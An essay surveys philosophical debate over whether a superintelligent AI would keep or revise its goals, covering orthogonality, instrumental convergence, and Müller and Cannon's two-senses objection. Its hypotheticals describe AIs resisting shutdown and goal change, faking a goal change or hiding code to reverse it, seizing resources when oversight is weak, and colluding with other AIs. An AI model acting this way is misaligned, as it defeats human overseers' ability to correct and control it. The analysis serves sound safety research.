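A superintelligence that started with a bad goal might reconsider it and choose a better one. The usual test case is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It became well known after Bostrom used it as an illustration rather than a forecast in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). If the machine were powerful enough, it would turn everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

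The reasoning that it would stick to paperclips goes back to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008). The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, restates it in answer to Müller and Cannon (2021), who object that the standard argument for danger from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. In steps, it runs:

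1. An agent chooses the action that it expects to serve its present final goal best.
2. Replacing its final goal is one of the actions it can choose, so it judges this by its present goal too.
3. After the replacement it would work for the new goal, and would usually achieve less of what it wants now.
4. So it will usually expect to do better by keeping its present goal.
5. So it will usually keep that goal, and it has a reason to stop anyone else from changing it.

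The paperclip maximiser's only standard for comparing goals is the number of paperclips that would result. Adopting the goal of preserving ecosystems would result in fewer paperclips, so the machine would reject it, even if it fully understood the arguments for it.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above the narrow standard of making paperclips. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal must always have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal", not simply to make paperclips. He later conceded that this reply is slightly circular. It assumes that a machine could keep the simple goal permanently, which would be false if moral truths motivated every sufficiently intelligent mind.

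The argument depends mostly on step 1, which describes an agent with a definite goal that governs all its choices. People aren't much like that. Bostrom observes that we often seem happy to let our values drift, perhaps because we don't know exactly what they are. A trained system with a jumble of learned heuristics might drift too, at least until it became more coherent. The argument also covers only changes that the agent chooses, so it doesn't rule out an engineer retraining a system before it can resist.

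The same five steps apply to an agent with good goals. A machine that cared about patients would have just as much reason to go on caring, since it would expect patients to suffer if it stopped. So goal preservation is harmful only if the initial goals are bad, and it makes those initial goals very important. Dung therefore predicts that a superintelligence whose final goals are bad for humanity would usually keep them, however good its moral judgment.

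### When a change of goal serves the old one

Step 3 contains the word "usually" because an agent can sometimes get more of what it wants by ceasing to want it. In an example of Häggström's, a stronger AI that cares about ecosystems captures the paperclip maximiser, reads its goal from its source code and orders it to adopt the ecosystem goal instead. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser replaces its goal with the ecosystem goal.

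But the captive must believe the threat. Suppose it expects to make 10²⁰ paperclips if the captor leaves it alone, and trusts the promise of the heap. The expected number of paperclips from refusing is 10²⁰ times the chance that the captor is bluffing, so the captive should refuse if it thinks that chance is above one in a thousand. Häggström adds that the example doesn't seem to work on an agent that follows functional decision theory, a controversial account of rational choice intended partly to protect agents from blackmail. Such an agent might refuse every threat of this kind, so a captor who could read its code would have no reason to make one.

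Häggström had already explored such exceptions with two colleagues. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give three conditions that account for most of them. The agent must expect the change to serve its old goal, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its goal at least in part. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities.)

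Promises are the simplest case. An AI wants Alice's help today and promises to reward her tomorrow. She refuses because she can see that once she has helped, the AI will have no reason to reward her. If the AI first gives itself a strong aversion to breaking promises and lets her verify this, she will help and both will be better off.

Miller and colleagues open with a story in which a paperclip maximiser becomes benevolent for the sake of making paperclips. It realises that its programmers will switch it off unless they trust it, so it rewrites its goal, eventually giving a third of the weight to paperclips, a third to its programmers and a third to the flourishing of humanity. Later it becomes strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to, because human welfare is now one of its final goals.

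The story offers some hope, but its happy ending depends on the programmers being able to tell a real change from a fake one. Miller and colleagues point out that the AI would serve its old goal even better by only pretending to change. It could also make the change and hide a program that would later reverse it. So people would need a reliable way to read a machine's goals while the machine still depended on their trust.

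An agent that changes its goal to influence others won't necessarily become nicer, either. If two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that cannot bear to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary partner, though two such agents will get nothing. An agent might also make itself vengeful so that its threats are believable.

Even honesty can put an AI at a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues describe an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroy it if it knows the castle is weak, and only raid the fields if it is unsure. An AI that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak, and the AI loses the castle half the time. If everyone knows that the AI can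 lie, the attacker learns nothing from its announcements and always raids the fields. If losing the castle is a loss of 100 and a raid is a loss of 10, an AI that cannot lie loses 50 on average and one that can lie loses 10.

A series of changes that each make sense at the time can also defeat an AI's original goal. For example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser seal an alliance by each adopting the goal of making both. A powerful third AI, whose goals favour thumbtacks and oppose paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because under their joint goal the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The first machine now opposes paperclips, which were all it originally aimed to make. If people persuaded an AI to care about them, a later bargain could likewise remove that concern.

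How much an AI changes its goal depends on its surroundings. An AI that is far stronger than everyone else has no need to impress anybody and keeps its goal. One with a few powerful neighbours will probably make some changes. Miller and colleagues expect that when many equally matched AIs compete to survive, those that put more weight on influencing others will win more resources, until almost nothing remains of the survivors' original goals. Nearly all of them would then share a goal that suits survival but need not include any concern for humans.

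Miller and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. They accept a weak version, that each such combination is possible in some environment. The counterexamples therefore do not affect Armstrong's claim about which agents can exist. They also do not affect the application that worries people most, because Miller and colleagues agree that the full thesis holds for an AI that dominates its surroundings.

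Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. Designers can freely choose the final goal if almost any point can be the end of a path, and have no choice if every path leads to the same point. There might instead be a moderate number of end points, some much better for people than others. Designers would then have to give a machine an initial goal that leads to a good one.

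### Three routes from intelligence to good conduct

*Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) examines three ways in which greater intelligence might make an agent treat people better. The agent might see that behaving well benefits it, acquire a lasting disposition to behave well, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman argue that each is either insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI unless its designers deliberately provide for it.

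LessWrong's *Benevolence*, an encyclopedia entry that Joshua Fox helped to edit, explains that humans often cooperate because they expect a favour in return, want a good reputation, or live among people who punish bad behaviour. These motives all depend on other people's power to help or harm, so the entry concludes that good conduct benefits an AI only while humans have roughly as much power as it does.

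A lasting disposition, such as the aversion to breaking promises that the AI gave itself, would continue after the rewards had stopped. But the AI acquired this aversion only because Alice had something it needed and could check that the change was real. An AI that was already dominant would have no such reason to acquire a lasting disposition.

Coming to value human welfare for its own sake is the only one of the three that amounts to benevolence by itself. People do sometimes change in this way. For example, the courier who drives medicine to a remote clinic for a bonus may get to know the patients, and after a few years he might make the trip for nothing. The LessWrong entry, which credits Kant with describing this kind of moral shift, calls it unlikely in a sufficiently powerful AI because changing its final goal usually makes an agent less likely to achieve the goals it has. That is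 a good reason for an AI not to choose the shift. But the courier didn't choose it, and an AI that kept learning from experience might change in a similar way unless it took precautions.

### Good conduct that pays

Suppose a paperclip maximiser buys steel from a town. Trading is worth 100 to it, while seizing the steelworks is worth 150 if the attempt succeeds and nothing if the town stops it. If q is the chance that the town stops it, seizing is worth 150 × (1 − q) on average, which is more than 100 whenever q is below one third.

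| Chance that the town stops it | Expected value of seizing | Value of cooperating | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 100 | Cooperating |
| 40% | 90 | 100 | Cooperating |
| 20% | 120 | 100 | Seizing |
| 5% | 142.5 | 100 | Seizing |

The AI's goal is the same throughout the table. It behaves equally well at 60% and at 40%, so the town couldn't tell from its behaviour that the chance was approaching one third.

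Growing capability can lower q. A more capable AI is better at predicting when the guards will be looking, hiding its preparations and persuading the staff. It may also be able to copy itself, so that switching off one machine no longer stops it. But q also depends on the town's abilities, so a town that improved its defences at the same rate could keep q the same.

Capability also affects the value of each option. Seizing is the better option when q is below 1 minus the value of cooperating divided by the value of a successful seizure. If the AI became more productive as a partner and trade was worth 140, the threshold would fall from 33% to about 7%, and the town would be safer. If instead the AI learned to run the steelworks without any workers, a successful seizure might be worth 400. The threshold would then rise to 75%, and the town would need much better guards to deter a seizure.

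Repeated dealings can make cooperation much more attractive. If trade is worth 100 a year to the AI, and each year there is a 90% chance that it will continue for another, the AI can expect 1,000 from trade in total. It would be foolish to risk that for a single load of steel, which would gain it at most 150. But if a successful seizure gives it the steelworks for good, it gains 150 a year for as long as it would have traded, or 1,500 in total, and the threshold is again one third. A long relationship therefore protects the town only while the town has something the AI needs and cannot take by force.

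Reputation can help restrain an AI, because one that robs a town may find that no other town will trade with it. Miller and colleagues think this may restrain an AI less than a human. After cheating, an AI could publicly rewrite its goal so that future partners could trust it, which means it has less to lose by cheating.

A strong rival can make trading the better choice again. If the town alone has a 20% chance of stopping the AI, the AI does better by seizing. Suppose a second AI depends on the same steelworks and has an independent 40% chance of stopping the first. The chance that neither succeeds is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so seizing is worth only 72 and the first AI goes back to trading. But the second AI could instead join the first. If the two together could seize something worth 300 and share it equally, and the town still had only a 20% chance of stopping them, each could expect 0.8 ×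 150 = 120.

Miller and colleagues suggest that even an AI with no rivals on Earth might treat life here well, in case it later met powerful agents elsewhere in the universe and wanted their trust. This is possible, but it would be very weak protection for humanity, since it depends on the AI's guesses about agents that may not exist.

### Cannon's reply

Lincoln Cannon's *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010) responds to a talk by Fox on the same theme. Cannon completely agrees with Fox that engineers should carefully build in benevolence instead of waiting for it to emerge, but he doubts several of the talk's arguments.

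Fox had used horses to show how little protection there is for those who cannot reward or punish. Cannon points to the growing influence of the animal rights movement, and the strong do sometimes become kinder to the weak. But horses haven't become more powerful, so where their treatment has improved, it is because some humans care about them. The example shows that a species with social instincts can extend its sympathy, but not whether a machine without those instincts would.

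Cannon also asks whether an AI could succeed at winning chess games, making money or curing cancer if it destroyed everything those pursuits depend on. An AI that did so by accident would be rather stupid, but an intelligent one could preserve only what its goal required. To keep winning at chess, it might need a board and an opponent, which could be another machine, but it could do without everyone else.

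Cannon's strongest point is his reply to Fox's claim that a superintelligence would not have the competing goals that make people change over time. He argues that humans and even existing computer programs have competing goals and adjust their behaviour to the context. This weakens step 1 of the goal-preservation argument, which depends on the AI having a single settled goal. An AI with several competing goals could shift its priorities as circumstances changed, and some of those shifts might favour people. But having competing goals does not make a shift towards kindness more likely than a shift away from it. Cannon also suggests that the evolutionary pressures that made humans more benevolent would act on a superintelligence. If so, they would presumably work best among agents that need one another, as humans do, and a dominant AI might not need anyone.

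### Common means and conflicting goals

The paperclip maximiser is dangerous because of what its goal requires, not because it is hostile to people. Many other goals require much the same things. Omohundro argues that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without careful design, because it would resist being switched off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

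Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that some instrumental goals are useful for so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent that still exists next year can do more for its goal, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life. For software that can copy itself exactly, keeping the final goal intact may matter more than the survival of any one copy, because losing a copy does little harm. Greater intelligence strengthens these tendencies, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it reach its goal.

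J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to test the idea on agents whose desires are selected at random. Gallow finds that such agents, if rational, would still tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, and would tend to preserve their desires, as Bostrom predicted. However, these are only tendencies, and random selection is a poor model of what developers do.

Even if AIs seek power, it is disputed whether they would cause destruction. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that attempts to give powerful AIs human values could well fail, partly because AIs' goals will conflict with ours. Their critic Rory Svarc replies that conflict need not end in catastrophe. States, for example, seek power and have conflicting goals, yet they don't inevitably destroy one another. A state may also care at least modestly about people in other countries.

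Cappelen and colleagues accept the general point but doubt that it applies to superintelligence. Peace between states depends partly on deterrence, which works only when each side can seriously harm the other. This is the paperclip maximiser's calculation again, with q close to zero. They add that over the thousands of years they are considering, states might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction too. They also suggest that AIs might have more reason to seek power if people treated them badly, for instance by constantly destroying and replacing them.

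Svarc's comparison shows that an AI's desire for power isn't enough to predict extinction. An AI that cared even slightly about people might spare them if doing so took few resources. The paperclip maximiser would not, because it gives people no weight. But Svarc is right that an AI's goals need not be so extreme.

Having many powerful AIs could help or hurt people. In a simple model that Cappelen and colleagues discuss, illustrated with a made-up figure of 30%, a single superintelligence with a 30% chance of having goals that suited humans would give people a 30% chance of surviving. If there were many superintelligences, 30% of them had such goals, and they all bargained instead of fighting, people would survive and could expect about 30% of the resources. Most people would much prefer the second case. But the AIs might fight, and the friendly ones might be weaker because their good goals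 had made them cost more to develop. Cappelen and colleagues also warn that unfriendly AIs might find it fairly easy to destroy humanity even with friendly ones around, in which case being outnumbered would not stop them.

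## Whether the argument for danger from AI uses intelligence in two senses

The orthogonality thesis cannot show by itself that AI is dangerous, because a machine with dreadful goals does little harm if people can switch it off. The usual argument therefore adds a claim about control. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the two claims use "intelligence" in different senses and so cannot be combined. (This is Michael Cannon, not the Lincoln Cannon who replied to Fox.) They set out the argument like this:

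1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and it would be out of their control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction.

Müller and Cannon call premise 1 the singularity claim. They trace it to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Premise 2 is the orthogonality thesis.

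They accept both premises, each on its most charitable reading, but think "intelligence" means something different in each. A simpler argument has the same fault. Every sister has a brother or a sister, and the woman who runs the ward is a sister, so she must have a brother or a sister. In fact she may be an only child, because "sister" means a sibling in the first premise and a nurse in the second.

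### General and instrumental intelligence

The singularity claim relies on what Müller and Cannon call general intelligence, which is human intelligence, but more of it. People would find it hard to control a mind that outthinks them in virtually every field. The orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal without reflecting on the goal itself. This is close to the goal-optimising definition, and Müller and Cannon cite Legg and Hutter among its sources.

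General intelligence plausibly includes instrumental intelligence, but Müller and Cannon argue that the case for danger from AI still fails. The orthogonality thesis would then hold for only one part of a superintelligent mind, and the other parts might still affect its goals. For example, a pharmacist's skill at arithmetic is compatible with any attitude to his patients, but some of what he knows about them might not be.

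The argument needs one meaning throughout, so they first try general intelligence in both premises. People can reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and a mind that greatly exceeds them should be able to do the same. Somebody brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing. To keep the orthogonality thesis, Müller and Cannon suggest, a defender might say one of four things about intelligent agents:

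- They cannot reflect on their goals.
- They can, but they would not.
- They would reflect on their goals, but never revise them.
- They would revise their goals, but not act on the revised ones.

Müller and Cannon reject all four, because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. But this only refutes the claim that no intelligent agent ever does so. Plenty of intelligent people never question their goals, or question them and keep them. The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so a single possible agent that was highly intelligent and kept a bad goal would support it. Its opponents have to show that no such agent is possible.

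Müller and Cannon also take the thesis to deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. But Bostrom's wording concerns only which final goals an agent can have, not what it can think about, so the thesis is consistent with a brilliant moral philosopher who keeps an awful goal.

### The Go-playing machine

The other way to repair the argument is to use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense in both premises. Müller and Cannon grant that a machine could have superhuman intelligence of this kind. The programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero already play board games better than any person, but they pose no threat because they have no information about the world beyond the board.

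A game-playing machine could become dangerous only by taking into account things outside the game. Omohundro's chess-playing robot does this when it sets out to acquire resources. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame, the range of things an agent treats as relevant to its problem. They regard the ability to move between frames as a mark of general intelligence.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle in order to win the war. The example is weaker than it looks, because a general who does this has only exchanged one instrumental goal for another. It would support their argument better if the general asked whether the war was worth winning.

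They then imagine a massively improved AlphaGo, called AlphaGo+++, and list fourteen thoughts it might have. Under the argument for existential risk, it could have four of them: that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, that it has a better chance of winning the more it dominates the world, and that it should kill all humans because that would improve its chances. Under the same argument, it seems unable to have the other ten, which include the thoughts that superior play is more honourable than bribery, that it is responsible for its actions, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, and that some things are more important than winning at Go.

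Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think of robbing a bank could not also consider whether winning matters. They write that the line between the two "seems to be arbitrary", because a machine that can work out what is relevant should at some point notice that reflecting on its goal is relevant too.

A defender of the argument can answer that the goal determines which questions the machine considers. Robbing a bank is relevant to winning at Go because the money might buy an easy game. Whether winning matters has no bearing on how to win, and considering it would leave less time for Go. The hospital's ordering system had the same limit on a much smaller scale, since it considered falsifying the shortage record but not whether 1,000 was a fair figure for a patient's suffering.

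However, the hospital had given its system that option, whereas AlphaGo+++ would have to discover bribery for itself. To do so, it would need to understand people well, and Müller and Cannon suspect that this includes understanding how people reflect ethically on their goals. They are probably right, but a system could understand such reflection without being persuaded by it, just as a butcher may know exactly why his neighbour became a vegetarian and still eat meat.

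Müller and Cannon concede that a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage, which might amount to a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly. They deny only that it would be a general superintelligence. This is a large concession on the question of benevolence, because it means they expect good will only from an intelligence broad enough to examine its goal, not from skill at reaching a given goal.

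### Considering a thought, accepting it and acting on it

Häggström considers the four options in his reply. He rules out a superintelligence that could not reflect on its goals, since by definition a superintelligence can do any kind of thinking that people can. He also rules out one that would revise its goals and then not act on them, because he defines an AI's goal as whatever the AI acts to achieve.

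He leaves open how often a superintelligence would choose to reflect on its final goal. People seem to do this more than other animals, so a superintelligence might do it even more, but he admits that this is a wild extrapolation and that the frequency may depend on the system's design. His defence therefore rests mainly on the remaining option, that a superintelligence would rarely or never revise its final goal because it would judge any replacement by the goal it already had.

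Häggström then points out that a thought can be "accessible" in two ways. It is weakly accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is. All fourteen thoughts are weakly accessible to a superintelligence. Strong accessibility can decrease as intelligence grows. In his example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false.

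He applies the distinction to one of the ten excluded thoughts, that killing all humans has negative utility if everything else is equal. For a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, utility means games won. If everything else is equal, the killing doesn't change the number of wins, so its utility is zero, and on this account the machine rejects the thought as false because it is intelligent.

But that works only if the machine's own goal fixes what "utility" means, which isn't what Müller and Cannon had in mind. They discussed the paper with readers on LessWrong, where Müller, commenting as VCM, explained that another item on the list used "utility" in the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's sense, in which pleasure increases it and pain reduces it. In that sense, killing everyone probably does have negative utility, and a superintelligence would accept this. Häggström also considers this reading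 and replies that the machine would agree but carry on regardless, because its goal concerns Go, not pleasure.

The machine can therefore consider a thought without accepting it, and accept it without acting on it. On Häggström's view, the machine would treat four possible thoughts as follows.

| Thought | Can the machine consider it? | Would it accept it? | Would it act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
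| It cannot win if somebody turns it off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stabbing its opponent would hurt her | Yes | Yes | Only if her injury affected its chances |
| Killing everyone would reduce total pleasure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some things are more important than winning at Go | Yes | Not if "important" means important to the machine | No |

The disagreement between the two sides is about the last row. Müller and Cannon would say that the thought is true whatever the machine's goal is, and that a generally intelligent machine could recognise this and change its goal.

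### Whether all intelligence is instrumental

Häggström also rejects the distinction between the two kinds of intelligence. He writes that he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve one goal or another. He proposes to treat all intelligence as instrumental until somebody finds a clear counterexample. The argument for existential risk would then use "intelligence" in only one sense.

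His claim could mean that every mental ability is useful for some goal. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't help him much, because the ability to question a final goal is useful too. It was useful to his captured paperclip maximiser, which secured an enormous heap of paperclips by giving up its goal. If instrumental intelligence includes that ability, Müller and Cannon can ask again what would stop a machine from using it to reach a better goal.

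Häggström's claim could instead mean that an agent's present final goal guides all its thinking, even its thinking about that goal. This would answer his critics, but they dispute that it is true. His evidence is that the paperclip maximiser reasons in the service of paperclips throughout his examples, but he wrote the examples that way. The claim therefore assumes a stable final goal, which is the circularity he admitted in his answer to Lindenfors.

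The circularity is less of a problem for answering Müller and Cannon than for showing that AI is dangerous. Müller and Cannon say that no single notion of intelligence fits both premises. To answer them, Häggström needs only a consistent description of an agent that is capable in every field and keeps its goal, and he can assume these traits as part of the description. To show that real machines would resemble this agent, he would need evidence that their goals are stable.

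Häggström suggests that people try out one goal after another because they have no clear view of what they want, so their flexibility may be a sign of confusion rather than intelligence. He compares a single-minded AI to a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. The comparison is awkward for his argument because many addicts wish they could stop. They judge their goal to be bad and still act on it, which looks very like the option Häggström ruled out by definition.

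Müller and Cannon have a similar difficulty, because they treat the ability to reflect on goals as a defining feature of general intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that intelligence could include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing, and would like machines that can disagree with people about final goals. Designers may build such machines. But people could still lose control of a machine that can't reflect on its goals, even if it doesn't count as generally intelligent.

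### The exchange with readers

On LessWrong, a reader pointed out that most people who worry about AI think only that it could escape human control, not that it definitely would. Müller agreed that the paper had meant "definitely", and that the argument might not need so strong a claim. He was right to concede this, since an argument for a risk needs to show only a realistic possibility.

Another reader proposed AIXI, an ideal agent that nobody can build, as a counterexample because it is plainly superintelligent and never changes its goal. Someone replied that AIXI cannot reason about its goals, and Müller added that the paper makes the same point. This reply preserves the claim that agents who reason about their goals may revise them, but it creates a problem for the claim that instrumental intelligence isn't enough for danger. AIXI considers every environment that fits its experience,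 including those in which bribing an opponent works. So, at least in principle, an agent can have a wide frame, one that extends beyond any game, without reflecting on its goals.

Müller said that generality is a matter of degree. He thought a machine would need a fairly high degree of it to threaten humanity's existence, and that this degree would make the orthogonality thesis false. The dispute is then whether some intermediate degree makes a machine dangerous without leading it to correct its goals. The paper gives no positive reason to rule out such a degree. It mostly raises the question of what would stop a capable machine from reflecting, and a defender can answer that some designs would.

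Readers also questioned where reflection would lead. One imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both became increasingly intelligent. Each might stay loyal to their own country, because the loyalty came from an accident of history rather than a mistake in reasoning. Müller replied that he and Cannon assumed the results of reflecting on goals would not be random. But they need a stronger assumption, as another reader noted, because machines might all systematically conclude that humans are their enemies.

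Müller conceded that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another, or of whether an agent needs some fixed goal by which to judge the rest. But he also complained that people who talk about instrumental intelligence tend to imagine what they themselves would do if they had the machine's goal. He thought they should explain what the machines now being built would do. That is a fair demand, and AIXI doesn't provide such an explanation.

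### Three conceptions in Bostrom's book

Before this paper, James Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence*, a 2018 series of posts, accused Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* of changing the meaning of "intelligence". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three conceptions of intelligence in the book: the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that humans can do, a single measurable quantity rather like IQ, and skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends.

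Fodor argues that Bostrom needs a different conception at each stage. A superintelligence can improve AI systems because this is one of the tasks that humans can do. It can improve itself at an accelerating rate only if intelligence is one quantity that feeds its own growth. It gains what Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers, such as hacking and social manipulation, only if it has the full human range of abilities, and it can keep an absurd goal only if intelligence is mere skill at planning. These are Fodor's own judgments of how likely each outcome is:

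| Outcome | All human mental tasks | A single quantity | Prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast self-improvement | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All the superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| An absurd final goal | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| No change of goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column of the table makes every outcome likely. The argument about speed is the most persuasive part, because an equation for accelerating growth needs a measurable quantity. A reader replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once. That is true, but each ability might reach its own limits. In any case, a machine can escape human control without improving quickly.

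The last column is less convincing. Fodor thinks that skill at prediction and planning would help with language, science and manipulation but fall far short of providing them. But Bostrom means prediction in general, which includes predicting how people would respond to a sentence. A broad enough skill at prediction and planning would probably bring most of the superpowers.

Fodor also finds it extraordinarily unlikely that an agent could ponder moral dilemmas, interpret poetry and examine its own desires, and still be sure that paperclips were the only thing worth pursuing. The same reader replied that some famous intellectuals have understood literature deeply and been talented at moral philosophy, yet had terrible desires. Such people show that reflection does not reliably produce kindness, but not that it would leave a goal as strange as paperclips unchanged, since no human has ever started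 with one.

### The argument with one sense throughout

Suppose "intelligence" always means the ability to reach goals across many domains, including engineering, research and dealing with people. This leaves open whether an intelligent agent would revise its goals. The argument then becomes:

1. People may build AI systems that are far more intelligent than they are.
2. If such a system worked against people, they might be unable to stop it.
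3. Intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, so such a system might give human welfare little or no weight, and might still do so after reflecting on its goal.
4. A system with a goal like that would probably gain by taking power or resources from people, and would try to.
5. So AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, and possibly of extinction.

The revised argument uses "intelligence" in the same sense throughout, and it now depends mostly on premise 4, which the original version left out. A machine that doesn't care about people won't necessarily get in their way. For example, the one that counts sand on Boracay might never leave the beach.

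*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise treats the orthogonality thesis as a premise needed in addition to the claim that power is useful for almost any final goal. It notes that nobody has yet given a satisfactory general formal version of that claim. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of the claim fail to establish a version strong enough for the argument for danger from AI. The claim's strength matters because the usefulness of seizing power depends on the circumstances, as it did for the paperclip maximiser that bought steel from a town.

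Müller and Cannon could still dispute premise 3 by arguing that a machine able to outwit people in every domain would have to understand their moral reasons, and that this understanding would change its goal. Dung, who defends the orthogonality thesis against them, notes that an opponent of the thesis has to hold that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain a system's final goals. The rebuilt argument makes it clearer that Müller and Cannon would need to show this, because they can no longer derive it from the meaning of "general intelligence".

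*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a different objection to premise 3. It calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it separates intelligence from values completely. Intelligence evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect a mind's knowledge and values to develop together, but not to expect the values to be kind.

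Müller and Cannon could make a better case from the vagueness of real goals. A machine told to look after the patients has to decide whether that includes respecting a patient's refusal of treatment, and its decision partly settles what its goal is. A trained system, whose goal nobody wrote down, might have even more to settle. This kind of reflection wouldn't need a standard that binds every mind, and a machine might do a lot of it. But it could make the machine's goal worse as well as better. Müller and Cannon allow that a superintelligence might find ethical arguments for human extinction.

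If there is a 50% chance that they are right and wide intelligence reliably corrects bad goals, a danger that would otherwise have been 10% is still 5%. Häggström reasons similarly about the possibility that moral truths would motivate any sufficiently intelligent machine. He is sceptical of it, but thinks it should lower everyone's estimate of the risk somewhat.

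## Whether knowing what is right leads to doing it

If wide intelligence does correct bad goals, something has to connect what an agent knows with what it wants. The most ambitious attempt to find that connection comes from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and whether any of them are true. The argument runs:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.
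2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know these truths.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has at least some motive to do it.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would have a motive to act morally.

Premise 1 is moral realism. Premise 2 contradicts moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths even if they exist. Premise 3 is the version of moral internalism that concerns motives. Under another version, an agent has only a reason to act, which it might ignore.

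The argument needs all three premises. Without moral truths, there is nothing for a clever machine to discover. Moral truths could also exist but be impossible to discover, however clever the machine, like the number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he died. And a machine could know a moral truth without caring about it. Häggström's Go-playing superintelligence could agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, and still do it. If the Ten Commandments were the objective truth about morality, and knowing that truth compelled obedience, the machine would not kill them.

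Häggström calls the combination of premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, because a universe would have to be remarkably benign for its laws to guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter strives for the good. But the universe might be like that, and he doesn't claim to have shown otherwise.

### How many philosophers accept the premises

Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, 65.35% of metaethics specialists accept or lean towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. These specialists divide more evenly over motivation, with 41.18% for internalism and 44.80% for externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right and have no motive to do it. Philosophers in general are similarly divided, and PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* gives 41.01% for internalism,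 39.33% for externalism and 11.69% undecided among 1,429 respondents.

These figures don't show how many metaethicists accept both realism and internalism. If the same people answered both questions, the overlap could be from about 7% (65.35 + 41.18 − 100) to 41%. If the two views were unrelated, it would be about 27%. Dung thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, in which case the overlap is lower than 27%.

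Moral realism and internalism are in tension. Realists usually treat a moral judgement as a belief about a fact, and people can believe most facts without caring about them. Many internalists treat a moral judgement as partly an attitude, such as disapproval. This explains why moral judgements motivate people, but makes those judgements seem less like discoveries.

Surveys can't settle which premises are true, and anti-realists don't have to give up on ethics. Häggström is sceptical, yet he says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily. But the argument for a moral superintelligence relies on a combination of views that probably only a minority hold, even among specialists.

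### The amoralist

PhilPapers defines an amoralist as someone who can make moral judgements about what they should do without having any motive to act on them. Philosophers dispute whether such a person is possible.

A professor of ethics might advise a hospital that treats snakebites. She can explain which of two patients should get the last vial of antivenom, and the doctors have learned to trust her. But knowing what is right doesn't affect what she does herself, and she would sell the vial if she could do it without getting caught.

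An externalist can say that she knows stealing the vial is wrong and doesn't care. A strong internalist has to deny that she sincerely judges it wrong. Perhaps she uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong, or perhaps she has never really grasped the word. Either way, the internalist agrees that a woman can talk like this and steal the vial.

Dung's reply to the joint argument depends on that agreement. Strong internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, not about how clever minds will behave. A superintelligence could announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. A strong internalist would add only that the announcement was not a sincere moral judgement, which Dung writes "is not comforting".

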